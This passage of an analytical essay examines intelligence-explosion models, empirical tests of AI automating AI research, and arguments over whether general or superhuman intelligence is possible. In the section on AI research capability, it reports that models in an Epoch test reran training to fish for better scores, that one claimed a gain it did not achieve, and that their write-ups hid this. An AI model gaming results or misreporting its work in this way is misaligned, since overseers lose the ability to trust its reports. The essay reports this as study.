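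Several commenters on Harris's EA Forum summary replied to Thorstad. One argued that the inputs to AI can replace one another. A developer who runs short of data can use computing power to generate more, or look for algorithms that need less. This makes it less likely that a shortage of one input would stop progress, though it would not help if every input ran short at once. Another commenter suspected that humans are close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves, in which case it would be strange for research to stall just above human intelligence.

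The most technical reply was that standard economic growth models predict acceleration even when ideas get harder to find, as long as AI can do most useful work and people can turn economic output into more AI workers. A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad had never called diminishing returns decisive, but had asked for an argument strong enough to outweigh them and had not found one. Writing Good's reasoning as an equation helps show what such an argument would need.

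### Good's argument in symbols

In Good's loop, abler machines bring about further improvement faster. A common way to write this is:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the ability of AI systems, dA/dt is its rate of increase, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent r determines how strongly present ability affects the rate of improvement. If r is 0, present ability has no effect, and A rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate.

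The behaviour changes at r = 1, where every doubling of A takes the same time. Each doubling is twice as large a step as the one before, but at r = 1 the rate doubles too. When r is 0.5, the rate rises only about 1.4 times, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. When r is 2, the rate quadruples, so each doubling takes half as long. The table shows the result if the first doubling takes two years.

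| r | First four doublings | Time to reach 1,000 times the starting level | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 2.8, 4 and 5.7 years | About 150 years | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2 and 2 years | About 20 years | Exponential |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years | Just under 4 years | Hyperbolic, reaching infinity at 4 years |

In the last case the curve approaches a vertical line, called an asymptote, four years from the start. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes a real system would reach it. Researchers who use such models expect them to stop fitting before that date, but A might already have risen by many orders of magnitude by then.

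To find out what r might be, recent papers start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers get about 1.7 times as much done. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each time A doubles, the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve falls to about 70 per cent of its previous level.

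Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let A stand for how efficiently they use computing power. A laboratory with a fixed amount of computing power, C, can run twice as many AI researchers whenever their efficiency doubles, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

This has the form of Good's equation, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when λ is larger than β, that is, when the extra researchers add more than the growing difficulty takes away. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, r is 1.25 and each doubling takes 16 per cent less time than the last. If β were 1, r would be 0.75 and each doubling would take 19 per cent more time.

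So ideas can get steadily harder to find without preventing an explosion. Moore's law, one of Thorstad's own examples, even counts against his argument. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the research needed to keep up that pace rose eighteen-fold. If λ is 1, these figures imply that β is about 0.2 and r is about 1.8. A research workforce that grew as fast as the transistor count would have grown far faster than the difficulty of improving chips.

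That calculation leaves out the ever more expensive factories that chip-makers also needed, which no number of AI researchers could replace by thinking. It also leaves out the experiments that AI research needs, which use computing power that the AI researchers also need to run on. Ignoring these limits is the mistake Kelly called "thinkism", applied to AI itself. If extra researchers mostly wait for results, λ is close to zero and r falls below 1. Ord adds that A in this model measures efficiency, so the model describes an explosion of labour in which AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

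### The time each generation takes

In Good's equation, an improvement immediately starts helping to produce further improvements. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can have a vertical asymptote.

Growth can be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. One example is dA/dt = A × log A, which could describe AI researchers who each become slightly more productive as their number grows. The logarithm of A then doubles at regular intervals, so A might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. Only a narrow range of equations with continuous improvement behave this way, but Ord finds that this becomes the normal result of very rapid growth when each round of self-improvement takes time.

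In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff first described a simple case that shows what an asymptote requires. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after takes six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into that time.

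If each doubling still took two years, computers would be only four times as fast after four years. Bigger improvements every two years would not produce an asymptote either. If successive generations multiplied speed by 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, computers would be about 1,000 times as fast after eight years. Growth would keep getting steeper, but speed would still be finite on every later date.

Ord proves that there are exactly two requirements: the generation times must add up to a finite total, and the improvements must add up without limit. It isn't enough for the generations to keep getting shorter. Generations of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on approach zero length, but their total grows without limit. The improvements can be quite small, and adding one unit of ability each time would be enough.

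Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time close to zero. An AI system can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model inside stays the same. Developing a better training method takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines might take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly begin as exponential at a human pace, then speed up as AI took over the research. Once the generation time could fall no further, growth would be exponential again, at a much higher rate, until it levelled off.

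Progress could still be very fast even if it stopped accelerating. If the generations in Solomonoff's example could shrink to one month but no further, computers would double in speed every month from just before the end of the fourth year, which is about 4,000-fold a year. Ord notes that even a tenfold speed-up of research with no further acceleration would put a decade of progress into each year.

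### How much AI research AI can do

All these models assume that AI can do the research. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a direct test of this assumption, which Owen and Bye (2026) summarise in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. Epoch asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for the later stages of training. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. In that method, an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

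By a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get better-looking scores by chance, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The final write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. Two newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data, and they still failed to match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

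Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a less definite task. They asked AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to answer the main research questions from two unpublished papers. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents had six days, and the people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rejected both.

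The agents could read the literature and run hundreds of experiments without help, but their judgement was poor. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, describes how the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day because of results from poor data. They then kept to unpromising lines of work and answered criticism by adding caveats. Both stopped with more than half their money unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, these failures resemble the ones Epoch found.

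AI does far better when somebody else has set the goal and a computer can score the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a standard test in which a model has to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable 5 beat the best known result for training a small image-recognition network quickly. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The newest model did much better than the rest, but none came up with a fundamentally new method.

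Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In September the company published an index of how its AI research and development is divided between Claude and people. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Here "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude does not work fully on its own in any area that Anthropic measured.

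OpenAI's agents do 3.1 working days of effort for every eight hours of human work, but researchers rarely use them for high-level planning, according to OpenAI data reported by Help Net Security in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how much it speeds up the work overall. If the tasks that Claude leads took no time and everything else continued at its old pace, Anthropic's research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain is probably larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. In March 2026, 130 of Anthropic's research staff estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI. The median estimate was four times as much, which the company thinks was somewhat too high. Ord suggests that governments might require laboratories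 to report generation times, which none of these figures measures.

Anthropic accepts that Claude is still much weaker at choosing what to work on, but doubts that this will limit it for long. It argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Claude's judgement may also be improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would do next. Its best model in November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64 per cent. Because Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the results show a trend among models but do not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

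### Where improvement would stop

Even a loop that works well has to end somewhere. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

- **Intelligence itself.** A perfect reasoner would still have to run experiments, and could not predict every chaotic system.
- **Resources.** The solar system has only one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
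- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may use computing power much less well than some other design.
- **Training data.** Developers may be unable to obtain data on some skills, especially those that people can't put into words.
- **The starting system.** Flaws in the AI that begins the process may stop it before it reaches any of the other limits.

The first two are too remote to matter much to whether machines can surpass people. Critics of language models have concentrated on data and on shortages of resources such as electricity. Anthropic describes a ceiling on algorithms, where no amount of data and computing power would give a model the judgement of a great researcher, and further progress would have to wait for a new design. The company thinks this unlikely because none of the abilities it can measure has begun to level off, but progress that follows an S-curve would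 look the same until it began to slow.

Some limits on self-improvement would prevent an intelligence explosion but still leave machines more intelligent than people. The writer Ramez Naam gives an example in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. Naam assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and that a team has built an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. This AI could design one 40 per cent more intelligent than itself. That one could design a successor only 19 per cent more intelligent, and the gains would keep shrinking until they totalled about a doubling. Naam correctly concludes that this would not be a takeoff, but the last machine in the series would be about four times as intelligent as the team that built the first. In another version of the argument, quoted by Gwern, the AI can design only a successor 70 per cent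 as intelligent as itself. It cannot improve on itself, but it is still twice as intelligent as its makers.

Naam assumes that people can build that first machine, which a critic of feasibility would dispute. But if people can build human-level AI, later progress doesn't have to accelerate to produce superintelligence. A system that started out as capable as a good researcher and improved by 3 per cent a year would be twice as capable after about 23 years and ten times as capable after 78. Diminishing returns could make those times much longer. They would prevent superintelligence only if improvement stopped or nearly stopped before machines had far surpassed the best people, and neither the complexity brake nor Thorstad's objections give a reason to expect that.

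## Whether intelligence is one thing that can be increased, 2017 to 2026

The equations for self-improvement represent the ability of AI systems as a single number that can keep doubling. Some critics deny that such a number exists. They think minds differ in too many ways for anyone to rank them, so "smarter than human" would have no clear meaning.

### Minds without a ladder

Kelly wrote in 2008 that there was probably nothing to prevent a machine from being smarter than people. By 2017, when he published *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his website, The Technium, he considered "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He complains that people picture intelligence as if it were loudness, on a scale with a mouse near the bottom, a genius near the top and AI about to go past the top. He compares this to the old idea of a ladder of evolution, which is mistaken because every living species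 has an equally long line of ancestors and none is further up than the rest.

Kelly challenges the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, a parrot, a gorilla and an octopus, but nobody has a measurement for ranking them. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which a person could not do. Calculators and search engines also each exceed people in one respect. Kelly expects engineers to invent many strange new minds, some of them better than people in many ways, "but no one entity will do all we do better". He argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do nothing especially well. He also asks what evidence there is that people are not already at or near the maximum intelligence.

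Kelly's last question, whether people are near the top of the scale of intelligence, makes sense only if minds share a common scale. His main claim is that they don't, so he has to set that claim aside to ask the question.

The main claim also rules out less than it seems to. Suppose a person scores 5 out of 10 at mathematics, 7 at writing and 4 at planning. A machine that scores 9, 3 and 8 beats the person overall only if writing counts for less than half of the total, which people could dispute indefinitely. A machine that scores 8, 9 and 9 is ahead whatever the weights. Superintelligence means being far ahead in virtually all domains, so it resembles the second case and doesn't require a single scale, though it still takes some judgement to decide which exceptions are small enough to ignore.

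In reply to Kelly, the blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that the skills that matter are those for predicting and influencing the world. A machine that surpassed people at all of these would be just as important even if it weren't the best at everything, for example if squirrels remained better at finding acorns.

"On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines", a 2017 parody of this kind of objection by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, argues that no machine could be larger than a person. One of its arguments is that "human-level largeness" means nothing, because size could be height, weight or volume. A lorry is larger than a person by all three measures. The parody fairly answers the claim that having many dimensions makes comparison meaningless. It doesn't answer Kelly's point about trade-offs, because a lorry can gain weight without losing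 height, whereas a mind might have to give up one skill to gain another.

### Chollet on brains and their surroundings

In "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017), François Chollet, creator of the neural-network software Keras, argues that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment and a culture. Yudkowsky quotes much of the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet says each species' intelligence suits its own way of life, so a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not last more than a few days. He adds that children who grow up in the wild never properly acquire language, and that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and few challenges that called for their talent. Even today, he says, people with very high IQs do not solve the world's great problems. He concludes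 that a better brain would achieve little by itself, because most human intelligence resides in civilisation.

Yudkowsky agrees that every mind depends on its surroundings but doubts that this limits intelligence to anywhere near the human level. People have walked on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it. He thinks comparisons between people are a poor guide to what a greater intelligence could do, because all human brains share one design and are much the same size. The cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket doesn't show that humans can't build one, and he thinks John von Neumann's life is equally weak evidence about what a mind a hundred times as large and a million times as fast could do.

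His main example is AlphaGo Zero. Human Go players fit Chollet's account well, since they learn from masters and a huge record of past games, and no one could reach the top without this help. AlphaGo Zero passed all of them after three days of playing against itself. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games without waiting for anything in the outside world.

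Language models partly support Chollet's view, because they got most of their ability from text that people wrote over centuries. But they also show that developers can give a machine much of the culture that Chollet thinks a mind needs, and more of it than any one person could read.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet also wrote that the "no free lunch" theorem proves there is no such thing as general intelligence. David Wolpert and others proved several theorems under this name in the 1990s. In the version most relevant to learning, every learner averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no problems, as *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains.

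The smallest case has two inputs, A and B, each with the answer yes or no, so there are four possible functions. A learner sees the answer for A and has to predict the answer for B. The table shows how well two simple strategies do.

| Function | Answer for A | Answer for B | Always guess "yes" | Repeat the answer for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Wrong | Right |
| 2 | No | Yes | Right | Wrong |
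| 3 | Yes | No | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Right | Right |

Both strategies are right for two functions out of four, and no other strategy can do better. If the answer for A is yes, only functions 3 and 4 remain possible, and they give different answers for B, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. The same happens if the answer for A is no.

Larger cases work in the same way. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that with *n* inputs, *k* possible answers and *m* inputs already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit what the learner has seen. At any unseen input, each possible answer comes from an equal number of them, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹. In one of the paper's examples, a function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions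 fit these three observations, and only one in nineteen of them returns 0 for 0, the answer most people would guess. A fairly short cubic formula also fits, and returns 9 for 0.

The theorem is correct, but its average treats all functions as equally likely. Suppose instead that in the two-input case, A and B have the same answer 90 per cent of the time. A learner that repeats A's answer for B is then right 90 per cent of the time, while one that always guesses yes is still right only half the time if yes and no are equally common. The first learner does better because it uses a regularity in the world.

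Regularities are rare among all possible sets of data. Goldblum and colleagues give a formula for how rare, based on compression, because a computer can store patterned data in a shorter form. The chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by even 20 bits is below one in 500,000, but real data usually compress a great deal. Different kinds of data also share some regularities. When Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into image form, networks designed for computer vision could learn from them.

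Wolpert himself, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), concludes that a learner's success depends on how well it is aligned with the real world. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter go further and call it absurd, in any real situation, to assume that all observations are equally possible. That assumption would make learning futile for people too. If the theorem prevented a machine from being better than people across the board, it would also prevent people from being better than lizards.

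The theorem does leave a serious puzzle about how any learner knows which regularities to expect. Past experience can't settle this by itself, because Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies when a learner uses earlier problems to learn which patterns to look for. Every learner must start with some bias that it did not get from data. This is a version of David Hume's eighteenth-century problem about why the future should resemble the past, and it applies as much to brains as to computers.

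Yudkowsky uses coins to show that some learners are more general than others. One rule always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias from the tosses. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 146 heads and 54 tails, that is 147/202, or 72.8 per cent, so the rule nearly matches the fixed one within 200 tosses, and it can learn any other bias as well. A person is more general still, and would notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, whereas Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads. None of these learners works in every conceivable world, but each copes with a wider range of orderly worlds than the one before.

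### Do skills have to compete?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel accepts that the theorem covers unrealistic worlds and prefers what he calls a "No Free Lunch principle". In a 2017 essay on his blog, The Intrinsic Perspective, he imagines an organism fitter than every other in every environment. It would withstand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, multiply faster than ordinary bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Although such an organism is easy to define, it is impossible to make, because an adaptation to one environment is usually a handicap in another. Hoel thinks the same is true of intelligence, and that specialists will always beat a generalist.

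Hoel's organism has to beat the best specialist at everything, which is a higher bar than most definitions of superintelligence set, since they require it to beat only people. A superintelligence could be far better at chess than any person even if a program built purely for chess always defeated it. One of Hoel's readers similarly argued that the speed of light limits how fast a machine can be, but still allows it to be very fast by human standards.

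The trade-offs in a human brain may also be a poor guide to those in a machine. According to *There are no free lunches*, people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, which a strict trade-off between skills would not produce. Evolution also shaped the brain to win friends and to run on little energy, and an artificial system could give up some social ability or energy efficiency for better reasoning. Software might also change its own balance of skills to suit each task.

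Hoel later added a note to his essay saying that he now expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He also admits that single systems have become good at many tasks without the separate modules he had described, but he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a more careful case against a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are so many possible goals and environments that any formula for combining them into one score will be arbitrary, and another equally reasonable formula will give a very different result. They describe AI as "strange intelligence", which mixes superhuman skill with mistakes that few people would make. Neither one bizarre mistake nor a high IQ score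 is therefore enough to show whether a system has general ability.

They also doubt that a machine will ever outperform people in virtually all intellectual tasks, arguing that people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines and brains work differently. Current systems are certainly uneven. But a difference in design is only a reason to expect a machine's strengths and weaknesses to form a different pattern from a person's. The machine's overall level of ability could still be high enough that its weakest skill is better than the best person's.

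### A score for every possible task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define a single scale in 2007. Their measure adds up how well an agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. Each environment includes a task, because it gives rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

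This weighting makes a general ranking possible. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved that the no-free-lunch result no longer holds for classification problems once simpler problems get more weight. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI isn't the best agent in every environment, but no agent has a higher weighted average. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score, because neither is computable.

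The more philosophical difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or technically on the choice of reference machine. Suppose one agent gets full reward in a first environment and nothing in a second, while another agent does the reverse. If the first environment takes 3 bits to describe and the second takes 6, the first agent gets 1/8 from this pair and the second agent gets 1/64. In a language where the lengths are swapped, the scores are swapped too.

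Any general-purpose language can imitate any other through a translating program, so description lengths in the two languages differ by at most the size of the translator. A translator of 100 bits could still change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, more than enough to reverse a comparison between two real systems, though theorists often treat the difference as a minor detail. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that almost any preference can pass for a preference for simplicity if someone picks the right language. They suggest measuring the length of a description relative to the information a learner already has.

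The measure is therefore not neutral, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect. But the choice of language can change which of two agents scores higher only when each does better than the other in some environments, because an agent that does better in every environment scores higher in any language.

Hoel complains that Einstein would do badly on this scale, because people are hopeless at most possible problems, such as instantly spotting two matching pixels on a noisy screen. If so, people are far below the maximum, which is an answer to Kelly's question. But a machine could also raise its score by getting better at tasks nobody cares about. Genewein and colleagues mention that one could count only the tasks that interest people now or will in the future, but many of the theory's guarantees would then be lost.

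### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch also doubts that a machine could be fundamentally smarter than people. He argued in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people already have the most general kind of mind possible, whereas Kelly thinks human intelligence is one unusual kind among a vast number of possible kinds.

Deutsch starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can carry out any calculation that another can, given enough time and memory. He holds that people are, in a similar way, "universal explainers", able to create and understand any explanation that any being could. If he is right, no alien or machine could have an idea that people were incapable of grasping. It could only think faster or remember more, and people can make up for that with computers of their own. He is also sure that people can build a thinking machine. He argues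 that the laws of physics guarantee that a suitable program exists, though nobody yet knows how to write it.

The weak step in Deutsch's argument is the one from calculation to explanation. The man in Searle's Chinese Room can carry out every instruction of a program without understanding what it is about. People might likewise follow every step of a superintelligence's reasoning and still not understand it. Science gives Deutsch some support, because people have come to understand stars and atoms even though these had nothing to do with their ancestors' survival. But his claim seems hard to test, because people could not recognise an explanation that was beyond them.

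Even if Deutsch is right, his argument rules out only superior quality of thought. It allows for the speed and collective forms of superintelligence, which are most of what a believer in superintelligence needs. A mind that worked like a good physicist's but ran a million times as fast would get through a thousand years of thought in under nine hours.

His reply that people can use computers too does not help much. A person can read a machine's results only at reading speed, so would soon be the slowest part of any partnership. People could avoid this by speeding up their brains, but Vinge counted improved human brains as one of the ways to reach superhuman intelligence.

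### General, universal or adaptable

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had been saying that general intelligence does not exist and that human intelligence is highly specialised. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that a brain, like a computer, can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

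LeCun and three colleagues responded in February with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They object that real brains have limited time and memory, and can deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They argue that people feel their intelligence is general because they can't perceive what they are missing.

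LeCun is right that people are not universal, as simple counting shows. A grid of 8 by 8 squares, each black or white, can form about 18 quintillion pictures. To remember an arbitrary way of sorting them into two piles, a mind would need one bit for each picture, or about 2.3 million terabytes. Nearly every way of sorting them has no pattern that would make it easier to remember. But no computer of ordinary size could do this either, and nobody would want it done. Hassabis can still call people general if he means across problems that have some structure.

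LeCun's side of the dispute does not support the view that people are near the limit of intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, is not good at chess compared with computers. They say that chess looks hard because humans are bad at it, and that writing a program to beat Carlsen is no longer particularly difficult.

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up human-level AI as a goal and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't do. They would measure progress by how fast it learns new skills. They expect it to rely on specialists, because training on unrelated tasks can make a system worse at each of them. For example, they write that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry.

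This proposal emphasises specialisation but comes close to describing superintelligence. If a system can learn to beat people at any task, its owners can make many copies and train each for a different one. Together, the copies would outperform people at every task, even if no single copy did. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that one system might contain its own specialists and pass each task to the right one, as some models already do. They reject definitions of general AI that they consider infeasible, so they presumably think their own is achievable.

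In *The Relativity of AGI*, published in January 2026, Majumdar draws a more sweeping conclusion from a short mathematical proof, that claims about human-level AI are undefined until somebody specifies the tasks. Majumdar defines general intelligence by several conditions, such as a high success rate over a range of tasks, and proves that whether a system meets them depends on how common each task is. The proof considers a system that does one task well and another badly. The system meets the conditions if the first task is the only one that ever comes up, and fails them if the second is.

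Another theorem concerns how fragile success is. If a system must succeed on 95 per cent of tasks and always fails one of them, making that task 6 per cent of the total is enough to put the system below the threshold. Majumdar calls the necessary change arbitrarily small, but the proof requires it to be larger than the permitted failure rate, which is 5 per cent in this example.

These results are sound as far as they go, and they are a good reason to distrust anyone who announces human-level AI without specifying the tasks. But they also apply to people. A surgeon who passes a test of operations would fail one of Chinese poetry, yet no one concludes that surgeons can't be more capable than toddlers. A claim that a machine exceeds people has to name the tasks, but once they are named, Majumdar's theorems put no limit on how well the machine can do them.

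## Mathematical arguments that human-level AI is impossible, 2019 to 2026

Some critics accept that human-level AI is a meaningful goal but argue on mathematical grounds that it cannot be achieved. This claim is stronger than a prediction of slow progress, because a sound proof would hold no matter what engineers later invented.

### Complex systems and missing models

The most sustained case comes from Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that a machine has human-level intelligence only if it can hold a convincing conversation about anything, and that for mathematical reasons nobody can program one to do so. They allowed that machines could manage conversation in narrow settings. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) extended the argument to intelligence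 in general, and Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defended it against its critics. It has four steps:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. A computer can reproduce what a system does only by running an adequate mathematical model of it.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system.
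4. Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

In the technical sense used here, a "complex" system never settles into equilibrium, its parts affect one another differently in different contexts, and the range of states it can be in keeps changing. Landgrebe and Smith contrast it with a "logic system", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. They say that faster computers would not help, because there is no model to run on them.

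The central mathematical idea in the argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long enough run is the same as the average over all possible runs at a single moment. In a bottle of still water, a single molecule eventually wanders everywhere, so a long record of its position shows the same distribution as a snapshot of all the molecules. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ, or the average over time never settles on a value.

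Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player tosses a fair coin each round, which multiplies their money by 1.5 or 0.6. The average of these is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins one round and loses another is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their original money, a loss of about 5 per cent a round.

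Suppose four players start with $100 each and get the four possible results of two rounds. One ends with $225, two with $90 and one with $36. Their average is $110.25, but three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the expected average is about $13,000, but a typical player has about 52 cents, because a few extremely lucky players have nearly all the money.

Landgrebe and Smith see a related problem with machine learning. Developers train a system to make few errors on a sample of data and hope it will also make few errors on later data. Statistical theory guarantees this only if the later data come from the same source as the sample. People and their surroundings keep changing, so the source changes. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample of human behaviour can be adequate.

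This goes further than the premises allow, because a system that has lost its guarantee may still do well. The gamble shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to learn, since anyone who watched a few hundred rounds could identify the two multipliers and work out all the figures above. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the example is too simple to generalise to real complex systems, which lack such regular patterns. Their argument then rests on the lack of patterns, which non-ergodicity alone does not establish. Human behaviour has plenty of patterns, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models have learned to produce mostly correct syntax.

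### Two replies from mathematics and physics

Defenders of AI sometimes answer with the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others proved around 1990. The theorem is that a neural network with a single layer of units between input and output can, with enough units, approximate any continuous function to within any margin of error across a bounded range of inputs. If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, a large enough network could therefore represent it.

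For example, one common type of network draws a line made of straight pieces, and each extra unit can add a bend. Ten pieces can follow the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.0025, and a hundred pieces reduce this to 0.000025. But the theorem does not limit the error outside the chosen range. If the ten-piece network continued its last piece to x = 3, it would give 4.8 instead of 9.

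Landgrebe and Smith make this objection, among others. The theorem applies to a fixed function on a bounded range, whereas people live in an open and changing world. It also proves only that a suitable network exists, not that training would find it. They are right that the theorem cannot show that human-level AI is achievable, but they acknowledge that it removes one possible obstacle, a limit on what networks can represent.

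The other reply comes from physics, and Chalmers's case for brain emulation relies on a version of it. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. This is now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. Ordinary computers cannot simulate quantum systems perfectly in Deutsch's strict sense, so he described a universal quantum computer that could.

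Landgrebe and Smith give three answers:

- The principle is a conjecture about physics, and nobody has proved it.
- A simulation needs the right equations and the exact starting state. For a brain this means the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings that the brain exchanges energy and information with. Nobody could measure all of that.
- Even a perfect simulation would follow only one possible course of events, and would not predict an open environment.

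The second answer is a good reason not to expect anyone to copy a brain particle by particle. But Sandberg and Bostrom assumed in their proposal for brain emulation that most of this detail doesn't matter. The third answer requires something that people can't do either. A simulated brain that responded to events as well as a living one would be just as intelligent, even if it couldn't predict them.

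The second answer also changes Landgrebe and Smith's claim. They say that nobody can obtain a complex system's equations and starting state, not that its behaviour would be uncomputable if these were known. Although they call their conclusion a mathematical impossibility, this makes it a claim about what researchers can discover in practice, which is much harder to settle by proof.

### Does anyone need a model of the brain?

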